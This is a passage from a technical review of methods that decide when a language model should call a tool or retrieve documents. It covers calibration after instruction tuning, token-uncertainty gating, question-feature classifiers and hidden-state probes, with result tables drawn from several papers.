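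The predictor trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems well but story completions only a little better than chance. Its scores were also poorly calibrated on new tasks. On story completion, they were so low throughout that their mean squared error was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would give. A developer who wants to use such a predictor for many kinds of query needs similarly varied training data.

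A predictor could also do well by learning which questions are hard for models in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models, which had learned from different data, to predict P(IK). On trivia questions that only the first model got right, its average P(IK) was 0.463, against 0.409 for the second. On questions that only the second got right, the averages were 0.408 for the first and 0.477 for the second. So each predictor had learned something about its own model, but the differences of 0.05 to 0.07 are small. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included an article containing the answer.

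### Calibration after instruction tuning

Models that call tools have normally gone through instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on example replies and often on people's preferences between replies. Kadavath and colleagues warned that models trained this way would be less well calibrated, and they briefly tested some that had learned from human preferences. Calibration looked very poor, but dividing every logit by 2.5 (a temperature of 2.5) largely fixed it on three tests.

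This repair would change a yes-score of 0.99 to 0.86 and one of 0.60 to 0.54. A system with a tuned threshold would make the same decisions either way, so only a system that treats the scores as real probabilities would benefit.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after instruction tuning. It measures expected calibration error, which groups predictions into ten bands of confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, so an error of zero means perfect calibration. The table gives this error on MMLU for the probabilities of the answer letters and for P(True), with the tuned models in their usual chat format.

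| Model | Letters, base | Letters, tuned | P(True), base | P(True), tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Tuning worsened calibration in every model on both measures, although the models also answered more questions correctly. The calibration error of P(True) rose by anywhere from 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.63 in Gemma 3 4B. Because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of each question, a model that called every option true with complete certainty would have an error of 0.75, and the tuned Gemma 3 4B came close to that.

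For the answer letters, tuning raised the average error by 13.1 percentage points, and the chat format added another 2.7. The tuned models' P(True) was on average 15.8 points higher when an answer appeared as their own reply than when the same answer came from the user. Developers can reduce this bias by putting the draft answer in the user's message.

Calibration error alone doesn't show whether the scores still rank queries well. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, give some evidence that tuning damages ranking too. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and tuned models and counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 such errors each, and the tuned models between 560 and 2,061. The size of the increase is uncertain, since for Qwen3-8B it was 35 times in one experiment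 and 10 times in another.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether agreement between repeated answers could separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned models, which is hardly better than chance. If tuning made yes-scores similarly uninformative, no threshold could make them useful. But these tests used the text of answers, and tuning may have less effect on yes-scores for a question about whether the model needs a tool or a search.

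The type of tuning seems to affect calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained only on example replies were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences with direct preference optimisation. Training on example replies uses a loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Preference optimisation rewards a wider gap between a preferred reply and a rejected one, so it does not push the probabilities towards the true frequencies in the same way.

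Most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a model scores better on average by guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) links this incentive to overconfidence. A model that has learned to guess when unsure may also be less likely to say that it needs a tool.

Training on the tool decision can have the opposite effect. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 4,000 tool-use queries with responses from GPT-4-turbo. Afterwards, most correct decisions had a yes-score of almost exactly 0 or 1, while the scores of wrong decisions were spread between the two. The researchers call this much better calibration, and it is useful because a middling score is now a sign of a possible mistake. However, they measured it on Metatool queries, and the result may not hold for other kinds of queries.

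### Access to token probabilities in 2026

Commercial APIs that give access to token probabilities usually return them as natural logarithms, called logprobs. The logprobs of Yes and No are enough to compute a yes-score, because ln P(Yes) − ln P(No) equals the logit difference d.

According to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*, developers can request logprobs only with reasoning turned off. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide. The yes-score is therefore unavailable for those two models.

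Even with reasoning off, access to logprobs has been unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 could get the logprob of the token the model wrote, but requesting two or more alternatives often caused a server error. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request still failed on GPT-5.4 mini. In another forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports that logprobs came back empty when the reply was forced into a fixed format. The developer wanted to use them to measure confidence in classification labels, which is very close to using a yes-score.

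A single logprob can still be useful because it gives a minimum for the yes-score. If the model writes "Yes" with probability p, "No" has a probability of at most 1 − p, so the yes-score is at least p. When the two words together have nearly all the probability, the score is almost equal to p.

Anthropic provides an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The interface ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves that field empty in its replies, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

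Google once promoted access to token log probabilities (logprobs) but has withdrawn it for Gemini 3 models. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* shows developers how to print the probability of each chosen token and its alternatives. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that this worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. J_Kvt was told that this was intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs.

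If logprobs are unavailable, a developer can estimate the same probability by asking the question many times and counting how often the model answers yes, but this is slow. With 20 replies, the standard error can be as large as 0.11. The example with eight queries required distinguishing a score of 0.93 from one of 0.90. That would take about 700 replies per query, which would probably cost more than the search.

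## Judging need from the uncertainty of a draft answer

The first-token method and the yes-score both use a model's assessment of itself. Another approach is to let the model start answering and measure how uncertain its word choices are. If "1952" and "1947" are almost equally probable as the founding year of a village choir, the model probably hasn't learned the year, so the system searches. The system keeps the answer when one option has nearly all the probability, as "Paris" might for the capital of France.

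Measuring the uncertainty of a draft answer avoids any bias towards "yes" or "no", because the model never chooses between those words. It also has the model answer questions, which its training prepared it for, rather than predict its own success. However, this uncertainty is an imperfect measure of need, because a search may not reduce it and the model can give a wrong answer with low uncertainty.

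Most tests of this approach use retrieval, in which the system fetches passages from a collection such as Wikipedia and adds them to the prompt.

### Four measures of uncertainty

Suppose a model drafts the choir's founding year as two tokens, "19" and "52". At the first position, "19" has a probability of 0.9 and "18" has 0.1. At the second, "52" has 0.4, while "47" and "61" have 0.3 each.

The length-normalised negative log-likelihood uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote:

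u = −(1/T) Σₜ ln P(aₜ | q, a₍<ₜ₎)

where q is the query, aₜ is token number t of the answer, and T is the number of tokens. For this draft, u = −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.4) / 2 = 0.51. Without the division by T, long answers would look uncertain simply because they contain more tokens.

Mean token entropy uses every probability at each position, including those of tokens the model did not write:

H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ pₜⱼ ln pₜⱼ

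where pₜⱼ is the probability of vocabulary token j at position t. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. The two positions have entropies of 0.33 and 1.09, so H is 0.71.

A third measure uses the gap gₜ between the two highest logits at each position. Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, convert the gaps into a score that rises with uncertainty:

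M = (1/T) Σₜ exp(−gₜ / 3)

The gaps here are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29, which makes M 0.69. A single small gap raises M more than the average gap would suggest. Gaps of 3 and 3 give an M of 0.37, while gaps of 6 and 0, which have the same average, give 0.57.

The fourth measure requires several sampled drafts. At each position, the system finds the most common token and computes the share of drafts that have a different one, then averages these shares. If five drafts all begin with "19", then continue with "52" twice, "47" twice and "61" once, the shares are 0 and 0.6, and the average disagreement is 0.3.

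The table compares this draft with the one-token answer "Paris", where "Paris" has a probability of 0.99 and "Lyon" has 0.01.

| Measure | Founding year | Capital of France |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Mean entropy | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Margin score M | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Disagreement | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The measures have different scales, so each needs its own threshold. Averaging can also hide uncertainty. If the model writes "The choir began in 1952" instead of just "1952" and gives each of the four extra words a probability of 0.99, the average negative log-likelihood falls from 0.51 to 0.18, although the probabilities for the year are unchanged. Using the highest entropy at any position instead of the mean avoids this.

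### Scoring the first 20 tokens

Wang, Wei and Ling call their method TARG, for training-free adaptive retrieval gating. It has three steps:

1. The model writes the first 20 tokens of an answer without retrieved text.
2. The system computes the entropy, margin or disagreement score of this draft.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system retrieves five Wikipedia passages and the model answers with them. Otherwise, the model answers without them.

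A developer can set the threshold without labels. If the system can retrieve for only 10% of queries, the developer chooses the score that 10% of sample queries exceed.

The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer, using the margin score. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, Natural Questions contains real search queries, and many PopQA questions concern little-known subjects.

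| Model and dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | TARG | Queries with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 60.8 | 57.6 | 62.2 | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 20.0 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 38.8 | 37.4 | 39.6 | 30.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 80.8 | 67.6 | 83.8 | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 35.2 | 24.8 | 36.6 | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 53.8 | 48.6 | 57.6 | 0.8% |

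TARG retrieved for at most about a third of the queries and was always more accurate than constant retrieval. But retrieving nothing also beat constant retrieval in all six rows of results, so any method that seldom retrieved would have looked good in this comparison.

The gains over never retrieving are also doubtful. Retrieving for 0.1% of the TriviaQA questions could change Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by at most 0.1 points, but accuracy rose by 3.0 points. Something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the prompt or how the model continued its draft.

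Wang and colleagues recommend the margin over entropy because, they argue, instruction tuning concentrates the probability on one token and so squeezes entropies into a narrow range. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 74.4% on TriviaQA when entropy was used to decide whether to retrieve, but the entropy threshold led to retrieval for 52.4% of the questions, on a test where retrieval usually hurt. The better evidence is that, when the queries were sorted into ten groups by score, accuracy without retrieval fell steadily as the margin or disagreement score rose, and less clearly as entropy rose.

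Thresholds transferred badly between datasets. One chosen on Natural Questions gave Llama-3.1-8B an accuracy of 68.2% on TriviaQA, compared with 83.6% for a threshold chosen on TriviaQA. In the other three transfers that Wang and colleagues tried, accuracy fell by 5.4 to 8.6 points.

### Scoring the whole answer

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, score a complete answer by its negative log-likelihood. They reason that retrieval is worthwhile when

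P(retrieval finds the right text) × P(the model then answers correctly) > P(the model answers correctly alone)

If the first two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, their product is 0.56, so the system should retrieve only when the model's chance of being right alone is below 0.56. The formula assumes that the model always fails when it receives the wrong text. The method uses the uncertainty of the draft as a guide to the right-hand side:

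1. The model answers in a single word or phrase, and the system computes u.
2. If u is no higher than the threshold, the system keeps the answer.
3. Otherwise, the model writes a short passage that answers the question. The system searches once with the question and once with this passage.
4. The system selects the three documents that best match both, and the model answers again.

The thresholds are strict. At u = 0.01, a draft triggers a search if the geometric mean probability of its tokens is below 0.99. The table gives average exact-match accuracy over five question-answering datasets, with the share of queries that triggered retrieval in brackets.

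| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 22.8 | 31.9 |
| Always retrieve, one search | 35.8 | 38.8 |
| Always retrieve, two searches | 37.8 | 39.8 |
| Two searches if u > 0.001 | 37.9 (92.4%) | 40.3 (83.5%) |
| Two searches if u > 0.01 | 37.8 (83.9%) | 40.3 (70.5%) |

The second search produced most of the improvement over ordinary retrieval. The uncertainty score let the system skip 8% to 30% of retrievals without lowering average accuracy. It helped accuracy most with the larger model on TriviaQA, where the system retrieved for 54.4% of questions at the higher threshold and scored 67.2%. The same model scored 64.6% when it always retrieved and 62.5% when it never did.

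### Simple measures against elaborate retrieval methods

The idea of retrieving text when a token has low probability is older than either method. FLARE, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks each token's probability as the model writes. When one falls below a threshold, the system retrieves text and the model rewrites the doubtful part, so one answer can trigger several searches.

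Repeated checks can make answering much slower. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the margin score throughout the answer, the share of queries with retrieval rose from 6.2% to 88.2% at one threshold. The time per query rose from about 4 to 21 seconds, and accuracy barely changed.

In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) compared eight elaborate methods, including FLARE, with 27 simple uncertainty measures. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. For each simple measure, they trained a classifier to decide from the score whether to retrieve. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the reference answer for the best method of each kind.

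| Dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Best elaborate | Best simple | Retrieval rate, best simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 81% |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 | 31.8 | 96% |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 28% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 45.6 | 38.4 | 98% |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 41.4 | 99% |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 10.4 | 99% |

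On the first three datasets, where one fact usually answers the question, the simple measures did about as well as the elaborate methods or better, with much less computation. The best elaborate method on TriviaQA was DRAGIN, a method related to FLARE that ignores common words such as "the" and rewrites the search query. It averaged 2.1 retrievals and 4.1 model calls per question, compared with 0.3 and 1.3 for the best simple measure.

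The last three datasets require the model to combine several facts. The elaborate methods scored 2.4 to 7.2 points higher than the simple measures there, though Moskvoretskii and colleagues call the two kinds of method comparable. The simple measures triggered retrieval for nearly every question, so using them was almost the same as always retrieving once. The elaborate methods could search again after finding the first fact.

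DRAGIN was close to guessing when predicting whether the model would answer correctly without retrieval, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.58, compared with 0.62 to 0.74 for mean entropy. Detecting what the model knew therefore does not explain DRAGIN's good results, which probably came from repeated searches and better search queries.

### When confidence-based retrieval pays

Dong and colleagues asked whether using the log-likelihood of a draft answer to guide retrieval beats a policy that ignores the query, such as retrieving one passage for a random half of the queries. They gave both policies the same limit on the average number of passages.

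The possible gain depends on how often retrieval changes an answer. Let r be the share of queries where retrieval corrects a wrong answer and h the share where it spoils a right one. A perfect chooser is right whenever either option is right, so its accuracy is

A(never) + r = A(always) + h

Perfect choices about when to retrieve therefore beat the better of the two fixed policies, always retrieving or never retrieving, by the smaller of r and h. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, five passages from a Wikipedia index corrected 14.7% of answers and spoiled 13.2%, so perfect choices could add 13.2 points. When the passages came from a small pool of documents for each question, retrieval corrected 33.7% and spoiled 3.7%, so perfect choices could add only 3.7 points over always retrieving.

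With a limit of two passages per query, using the draft's score beat the best simple policy by 5.1 points with the Wikipedia index and 1.1 points with the pools. With a limit of half a passage, it helped in all seven settings Dong and colleagues tested, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. At that limit, some queries must go without retrieval even if retrieval rarely does harm, and selecting those queries by the score worked better than selecting them at random.

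Low confidence helped indicate when to retrieve a first passage, but not when to retrieve more. Among queries whose answer changed with the first passage, the confidence score distinguished corrections from harmful changes with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. For the step from one passage to five, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

The approach can also work with tools other than search. Taktasheva and Dalton (2025), in *TAPS*, used a tool that labels a user's stated preferences so that a model can turn them into correct API calls. GPT-4o produced exactly the right calls 56.3% of the time without the tool and 55.5% with it. When the system used the tool only after an uncertain draft, the figure was 58.6%. Perfect choices about when to use the tool would have given 65.9%.

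Taktasheva and Dalton got their best results from one minus the probability of the model's prediction, which correlated at about −0.45 with call quality. Gaps between the top two options correlated only weakly with quality, although Wang and colleagues recommend them for question answering. Developers should therefore compare the measures on their own task.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about wording

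Critics object that token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as missing knowledge. A model that knows a choir's founding year might begin its answer with "1952", "In" or "It", so the first token will have high entropy. Measuring disagreement between samples has the same flaw when the system compares tokens by position, because one extra word shifts all the tokens after it.

TARG's results with different prompts suggest the problem is serious. With the same threshold, Llama-3.1-8B triggered retrieval for 45.2% of questions when the prompt asked for a concise answer and 75.8% when it asked for step-by-step thinking. Accuracy also fell with the step-by-step prompt, so the model may have been less able to answer, but the longer, freer wording of its drafts probably explains much of the increase.

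The simplest remedy is to ask for a single word or phrase, as Chen and colleagues do. Other methods reduce the weight of unimportant words. Semantic entropy involves sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same, so "1952" and "In 1952" count as agreement. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, report that it predicts accuracy with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 and takes five to ten times as much compute as a single answer.

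### Confident errors

A wrong answer triggers no search if the model gives it high probability. Wang and colleagues reply that confident errors that retrieval could fix are rare. With the margin score, they made up 0.4% to 1.4% of queries for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2% to 6.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

These percentages look small partly because retrieval fixed few answers. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, retrieval could correct 7.4% of answers, and the margin score missed nearly three quarters of those (5.4% of all answers). With Llama-3.1-8B on the same dataset, the score missed about a fifth of the correctable answers.

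The opposite error was also common. In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, retrieval spoiled more of the uncertain answers than it corrected. On PopQA with Llama-3.1-8B, it spoiled uncertain answers on 20.0% of all queries and corrected them on 9.8%. An unsure model is often right, and a search for a little-known person can return passages about someone with a similar name. A measure of the draft alone can't show whether the search will find good text.

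### The cost of the draft

A system that drafts an answer and then retrieves must generate text twice. If it skips retrieval, it can use the draft as the final answer, so the method saves time only when it skips often enough. Let P be the time for the draft, R the time to retrieve and answer, and s the share of queries that skip retrieval. The average time is P + (1 − s)R, which is less than R only if

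s > P / R

Dong and colleagues estimated P at 107 milliseconds and R at 146 milliseconds for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with one passage from the pools, so the system would have to skip 73% of queries to save any time. Across their settings with one passage, this figure ranged from 73% to 96%. When they compared policies that took the same time, the draft's score helped in only three of the seven settings, all of which used the Wikipedia index.

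TARG limits computation by stopping the draft after 20 tokens. That would have saved little in these tests, where answers had at most 24 tokens, but it could save a lot when a full answer runs to several paragraphs.

Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, tested a version that doesn't need token probabilities. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for a draft answer and a stated confidence between 0 and 1. Low confidence triggered retrieval and a second answer. On 3,000 questions, the method's average F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 0.483, compared with 0.467 for always retrieving and 0.401 for never retrieving. The method retrieved 20.4% fewer passages than always retrieving but used 28.2% more tokens.

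The evidence that confidence improved the choice is weaker than the average suggests. Of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, only two showed a significant gain over always retrieving, and one showed a significant loss. One gain was for GPT-5.5 on Natural Questions, where F1 rose by 0.034 although the system skipped retrieval for only 1.2% of questions. Skipping retrieval on those questions could have raised F1 by at most 0.012, so most of the gain must have come from drafting an answer first or from a difference in the prompts.

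A full draft takes much more compute with a reasoning model, because its thinking can run to 12,000 to 25,000 tokens. It may also become clear only halfway through the reasoning that the model lacks a fact. Guo and colleagues therefore check for uncertainty after each reasoning step. They combine the model's stated confidence, the agreement between sampled continuations, and how well the document collection covers the names in that step. On MuSiQue, their system had an F1 of 71.2% with 1.8 searches per question, compared with 65.4% and 3.4 searches for a method that retrieves at fixed intervals. Their system also includes a trained policy for deciding when to search, so the uncertainty measure accounts for only part of the improvement.

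### Predicting need from the question alone

In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) predict the need for retrieval from the question, without a draft answer. They trained classifiers on 27 features, such as the type of question, the number of reasoning steps it requires, and how often its subject appears in a large text collection. They also measured the subject's popularity by Wikipedia page views. The idea is that models learn more about subjects that people write about often, so a question about France is less likely to need a search than one about a village choir.

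They used the same six datasets and the same model as Moskvoretskii and colleagues. On TriviaQA, using popularity to decide when to retrieve led to retrieval for 15% of questions and an accuracy of 63.2%. Using the highest token entropy in a draft led to retrieval for 22% of questions and an accuracy of 65.0%. Never retrieving gave 63.6%. On the other five datasets, popularity triggered retrieval for 84% to 100% of questions, so its accuracy was close to that of always retrieving.

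Marina and colleagues conclude that question features do better than uncertainty on complex questions. Their conclusion rests largely on MuSiQue, where a combination of all the features scored 12.2%, compared with 10.6% for the best uncertainty measures in their table. But that combination triggered retrieval for every question, so the decision to retrieve can't explain why it scored higher than ordinary constant retrieval, which scored 10.0%.

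Some of the features depend on the model or require a search. One group uses the model's own statements about how well it knows each subject, which the researchers collect in advance. Another measures how relevant the retrieved text is, so the system must run a search before it can use this group to decide whether one is needed.

Page views are easy to look up, but they give every model the same score, whether small or large, so the developer must retrain the classifier to reflect what each one knows. They also measure how popular a subject is, not how well known a given fact about it is. Napoleon's page has many views, but a model may still need a search to find out what he ate on a particular day.

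## Reading need from the model's hidden states

A score based on page views is the same for every model, whereas hidden states come from the model that has to answer. The probes described here use hidden states to predict whether a query needs a tool. They are linear, which means they multiply each number in the hidden state by a weight and add up the results.

### What the yes/no comparison leaves out

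The yes-score also depends on a linear reading of a hidden state. To get the logit of a word, the model multiplies the last layer's hidden state h, after rescaling it, by a list of weights for that word. The difference between the two logits is therefore

d = z_Y − z_N = (u_Y − u_N) · h

where u_Y and u_N are the weights for "Yes" and "No", and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. Training set these weights to predict text in general, not to detect the need for a tool.

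Suppose h has only two numbers and u_Y − u_N is (1, 0). Two queries with hidden states (2, 3) and (2, −3) both give d = 2 and a yes-score of 0.88. A probe with weights (0, 1) gives them scores of 3 and −3. If the second number tracks tool need, the probe can separate the two queries, but no threshold on the yes-score can. A probe can also use earlier layers, which may contain information the last layer lacks.

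In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) found that probes on models' hidden states classified queries more accurately than the models did in their written answers. Each query was classified by whether it requires outside information, whether it requires processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking. Across four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes got all three properties right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 test queries. The models, given written definitions and four examples, got all three right for only 54% to 69%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was widest for outside information, where the probe scored 97.3% and the model's answers scored 78.8%.

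The probes had an advantage because they learned from 1,600 labelled queries, while the models saw only four. Some labels follow conventions that are hard to guess. For example, "Find a hotel" counts as a request that changes nothing, even if the user plans to book. Part of the gap between the probes and the models may therefore come from the probes having learned the labelling rules. The labels are also the same for every model, so they describe the request and not the model's limits.

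Sun and colleagues give another example of a gap, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, it almost stopped calling tools, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. A probe on its hidden states still predicted need with an AUROC of 0.93. The researchers conclude that the model represented the need but could not express it. But they also report cases where the model wrote that it intended to call a tool and then failed to write a valid call, so in those cases it did express the need.

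### A probe from contrasting prompts

Li and colleagues call their method MeCo, after "meta-cognition", their term for a model's ability to assess its own limits. They build the probe without labels for tool need:

1. A commercial model writes queries about tool use, each with a yes/no answer and a short explanation.
2. The researchers put each query into two prompts. One describes an assistant with strong meta-cognition, aware of its limitations. The other describes an assistant with weak meta-cognition, often unaware of them.
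3. They add the same answer to both prompts and record the hidden state at each token of the answer.
4. They subtract one hidden state from the other and reverse the sign of every second difference.
5. They compute the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction in which they vary most.

The sign reversal matters because principal component analysis measures variation around the average. For example, the differences (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5) have an average of (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves variation only in the second number, so the analysis would miss the 3 they share. Reversing the sign of the second difference gives (3, 0.5) and (−3, 0.5), whose average is (0, 0.5). Subtracting that leaves variation only in the first number.

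Each answer token provides one pair of hidden states, so fewer than ten queries can provide 256 pairs. Li and colleagues found that a probe needs little more data than that. On held-out examples, the probe for Llama-3-8B distinguished the strong prompt from the weak one almost perfectly. This is little evidence that the probe detects tool need, since the two prompts contain different words.

To make a decision, the system has the model answer yes or no. It then takes the dot product of the hidden state at the first token of the answer and the probe's direction to get a score. It uses one layer near the end of the model because scores from different layers have different ranges and averaging them worked badly.

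Scores for "Yes" and "No" also have different ranges, because the score depends partly on which word the model wrote. MeCo therefore uses two thresholds. It changes a "Yes" to no if the score is below the yes threshold, changes a "No" to yes if the score is above the no threshold, and otherwise keeps the answer. For example, if the thresholds are 1.0 for yes and −0.5 for no, a "Yes" that scores 0.6 becomes a no, while a "No" that scores −0.1 becomes a yes, even though its score is lower. Choosing the thresholds requires labelled queries.

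Compared with the first token, MeCo raised accuracy on Metatool with a short prompt from 58.3% to 74.0% for Llama-3-8B, from 68.8% to 79.6% for Llama-3-70B, and from 68.5% to 74.7% for Mistral-7B.

Despite its name, the score may measure whether a query needs a tool. Li and colleagues say that a high score indicates accurate self-assessment, but a measure of accuracy should be higher for correct answers of both kinds. Correct "Yes" answers did score higher than wrong ones, but correct "No" answers scored lower than wrong ones. A measure of tool need would produce this pattern, because correct "Yes" answers and wrong "No" answers both occur on queries that need a tool. The researchers attribute the pattern to the effect of the word itself, which explains why "Yes" and "No" answers have different score ranges but not why the order is reversed among the "No" answers.

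### The When2Tool benchmark

Sun and colleagues ran each model without tools, labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it, and trained their probes on these labels. The tasks come from When2Tool, a benchmark they built with 18 environments, each with its own type of task and simulated tools. Fifteen environments have standalone tasks, and the other three have three-step tasks in which each step uses the previous result.

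The environments cover three kinds of task, each at three levels of difficulty. The table gives one example of each.

| Kind | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20 + 20 | (810 × 87) − 85 + 178 | The product of an 11-digit and a 12-digit number, minus a third number |
| Knowledge | The year of the Moon landing | The year of the Treaty of Tordesillas | The year of the "Accord of Velmorath", an invented event |
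| Multi-step execution | The output of code that counts the letters in "hello" | The output of a short loop that adds five squares | The output of a loop that runs 111 times |

Without tools, the six models tested solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium tasks and 15.5% of the hard tasks. Results differed between models even on the easy tasks, of which Qwen3-1.7B solved 37.0% and Qwen3-32B solved 82.8%. The same task can therefore have different labels for different models.

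### A probe trained on the model's failures

The When2Tool probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Sun and colleagues join the vectors from all layers into one long list x and fit a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to make p high for tasks the model failed and low for tasks it solved. For Llama-3.1-8B, x contains 135,168 numbers, but the researchers had only 900 training tasks. With so many more weights than training tasks, a classifier can match its training labels perfectly from chance patterns. The researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on 2,250 other tasks. The table gives the AUROC on those tasks.

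| Model | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Medium tasks were the hardest to rank for every model. Probes that used only a middle layer did a little worse, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.92. Probes trained on 90 tasks still reached 0.81 to 0.89.

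The signal was weaker on ordinary questions. Sun and colleagues trained new probes for Qwen3-4B on half of each of six question-answering datasets and tested them on the other half. The AUROC was 0.84 on TriviaQA, about 0.80 on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle, 0.75 on Natural Questions, and 0.64 on MuSiQue. The probe trained on When2Tool scored between 0.68 and 0.80 on the same questions without retraining. It did better on MuSiQue than the probe trained on that dataset, perhaps because a few hundred questions were not enough to learn from.

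### Turning the prediction into a decision

Sun and colleagues use the probe in a method called Probe and Prefill. It has three steps:

1. The system computes p from the hidden states of the prompt.
2. It compares p with a threshold.
3. If p is at or above the threshold, the system starts the model's reply with "I need to use a tool for this question." Otherwise, it starts the reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." The model continues from there.

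Raising the threshold reduces the number of calls, although one sentence in the paper's method description mistakenly states the opposite. With Qwen3-14B, calls fell from 2,128 at a threshold of 0.1 to 1,227 at 0.5 and 347 at 0.9. Accuracy at those thresholds was 94.3%, 92.4% and 66.0%.

With the probe's threshold set at 0.5, the model made 38% fewer calls on average and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. Telling the model in a prompt that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly saved about as many calls but lost 8.4 points. The probe saved more calls on easy tasks (0.66 per task) than on hard ones (0.24), while the prompt also discouraged many calls that hard tasks needed. The probe gave a better balance of calls and accuracy than the model's own yes/no probabilities, and it saved more calls than the fine-tuning the researchers tried.

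The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Accuracy, default | Accuracy, probe | Calls, default | Calls, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 88.3% | 2,709 | 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 88.5% | 2,118 | 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 92.4% | 2,211 | 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 90.1% | 2,404 | 1,155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 69.7% | 3,708 | 2,381 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 88.3% | 4,377 | 2,871 |

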